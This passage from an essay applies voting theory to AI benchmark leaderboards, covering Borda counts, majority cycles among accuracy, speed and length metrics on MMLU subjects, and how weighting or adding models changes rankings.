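But Borda's low scores probably come more from the data than from the rule. Suppose ten models answer a question, six of them get it right, and a tie is worth half a point. Each of those six beats four models and ties with five, which earns 6.5 Borda points. Each of the other four ties with three, which earns 1.5, so the gap is five points. If only one model gets the question right, it earns 9 points and the others earn 4 each, so the gap is again five.

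Borda therefore ranks models in exactly the same order as the number of correct answers when every model answers every question and each answer is either right or wrong. The differences in the table must come from something else, such as graded scores, a different treatment of ties, or the way the average combines tests of different lengths. Missing results are another likely cause. Ghosh and colleagues describe VHELM and LMMs-Eval as the more incomplete leaderboards, and a model that answers fewer questions has fewer chances to earn Borda points, like a candidate whom some voters leave off their ballots.

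The comparison also uses the average as the correct answer, although Ghosh and colleagues call the average suboptimal. It measures which method best reproduces the average, so someone who prefers Borda on principle could accept every figure and still prefer Borda.

The ranking also depends on the questions. Rankings based on 1,000 random questions had an average correlation of 0.93 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.83 for 1,000 questions retrieved for a single topic, such as neuroscience. A user with a particular purpose may therefore learn more from choosing relevant questions than from choosing a different rule.

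### Metrics as voters

Voters can also be different measures of performance. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. HELM records speed and answer length as well as accuracy. On the formal logic questions, three models form a cycle.

| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
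| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Majority rule gives GPT-3.5's advantage of 0.17 bytes as much weight as GPT-4's advantage of 25 percentage points in accuracy.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects and conclude that cycles are widespread. But they checked every set of three models against every set of three metrics from a pool of six. With 22 models, that makes up to 30,800 combinations per subject, and they counted a subject if even one combination produced a cycle. Cycles therefore exist in most subjects, but someone who picks a few models and metrics would rarely find one.

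Their other experiments give a better idea of the frequency. They tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on each subject, a total of 198,702 profiles. Majority preferences were free of cycles in 93.7% of these, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same size.

That rate also makes the majorities look more consistent than they would with more varied metrics, because four of the six metrics in this test were slightly different measures of accuracy. The majorities never formed a cycle with three accuracy metrics, but they were consistent in only 81% of profiles with one accuracy metric plus time and length.

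The top place was a little more secure than the full ranking. In profiles based on accuracy, time and length, one model beat every other by majority in 3,965 of 4,731 cases (84%), and the majority results formed a consistent ranking of all the models in 3,825 (81%). Gordienko and colleagues then resampled the test questions for those 3,825 profiles. On average, the original winner still beat every rival in 87% of samples, while the full ranking stayed the same in 76%.

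Adding a model also tended to affect the lower places. The 15 most accurate models in each subject were ranked by their average place on the three metrics, which is equivalent to Borda, and then one more model was added. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least one of the 105 pairs among the original 15. On world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth but left the top two unchanged.

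The top place can change if metrics of one kind outnumber the rest. In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues compared seven small models on performance, computational efficiency and social bias, with four efficiency measures for every test. DeBERTa came first on performance. Under Borda, the many efficiency measures favoured smaller models. When the performance metrics were given 40% of the weight and the other two groups 30% each, DistilBERT came first. When they ranked the models within each group and combined the three rankings with the same weights, ALBERT won.

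Users can break a cycle among metrics by giving more weight to the metrics that matter most to them. If accuracy counts twice in the formal logic example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by three votes to one and ties with GPT-3.5, so the cycle disappears. This is much harder to justify for human votes such as LMArena's, because it would mean counting some people's preferences twice.
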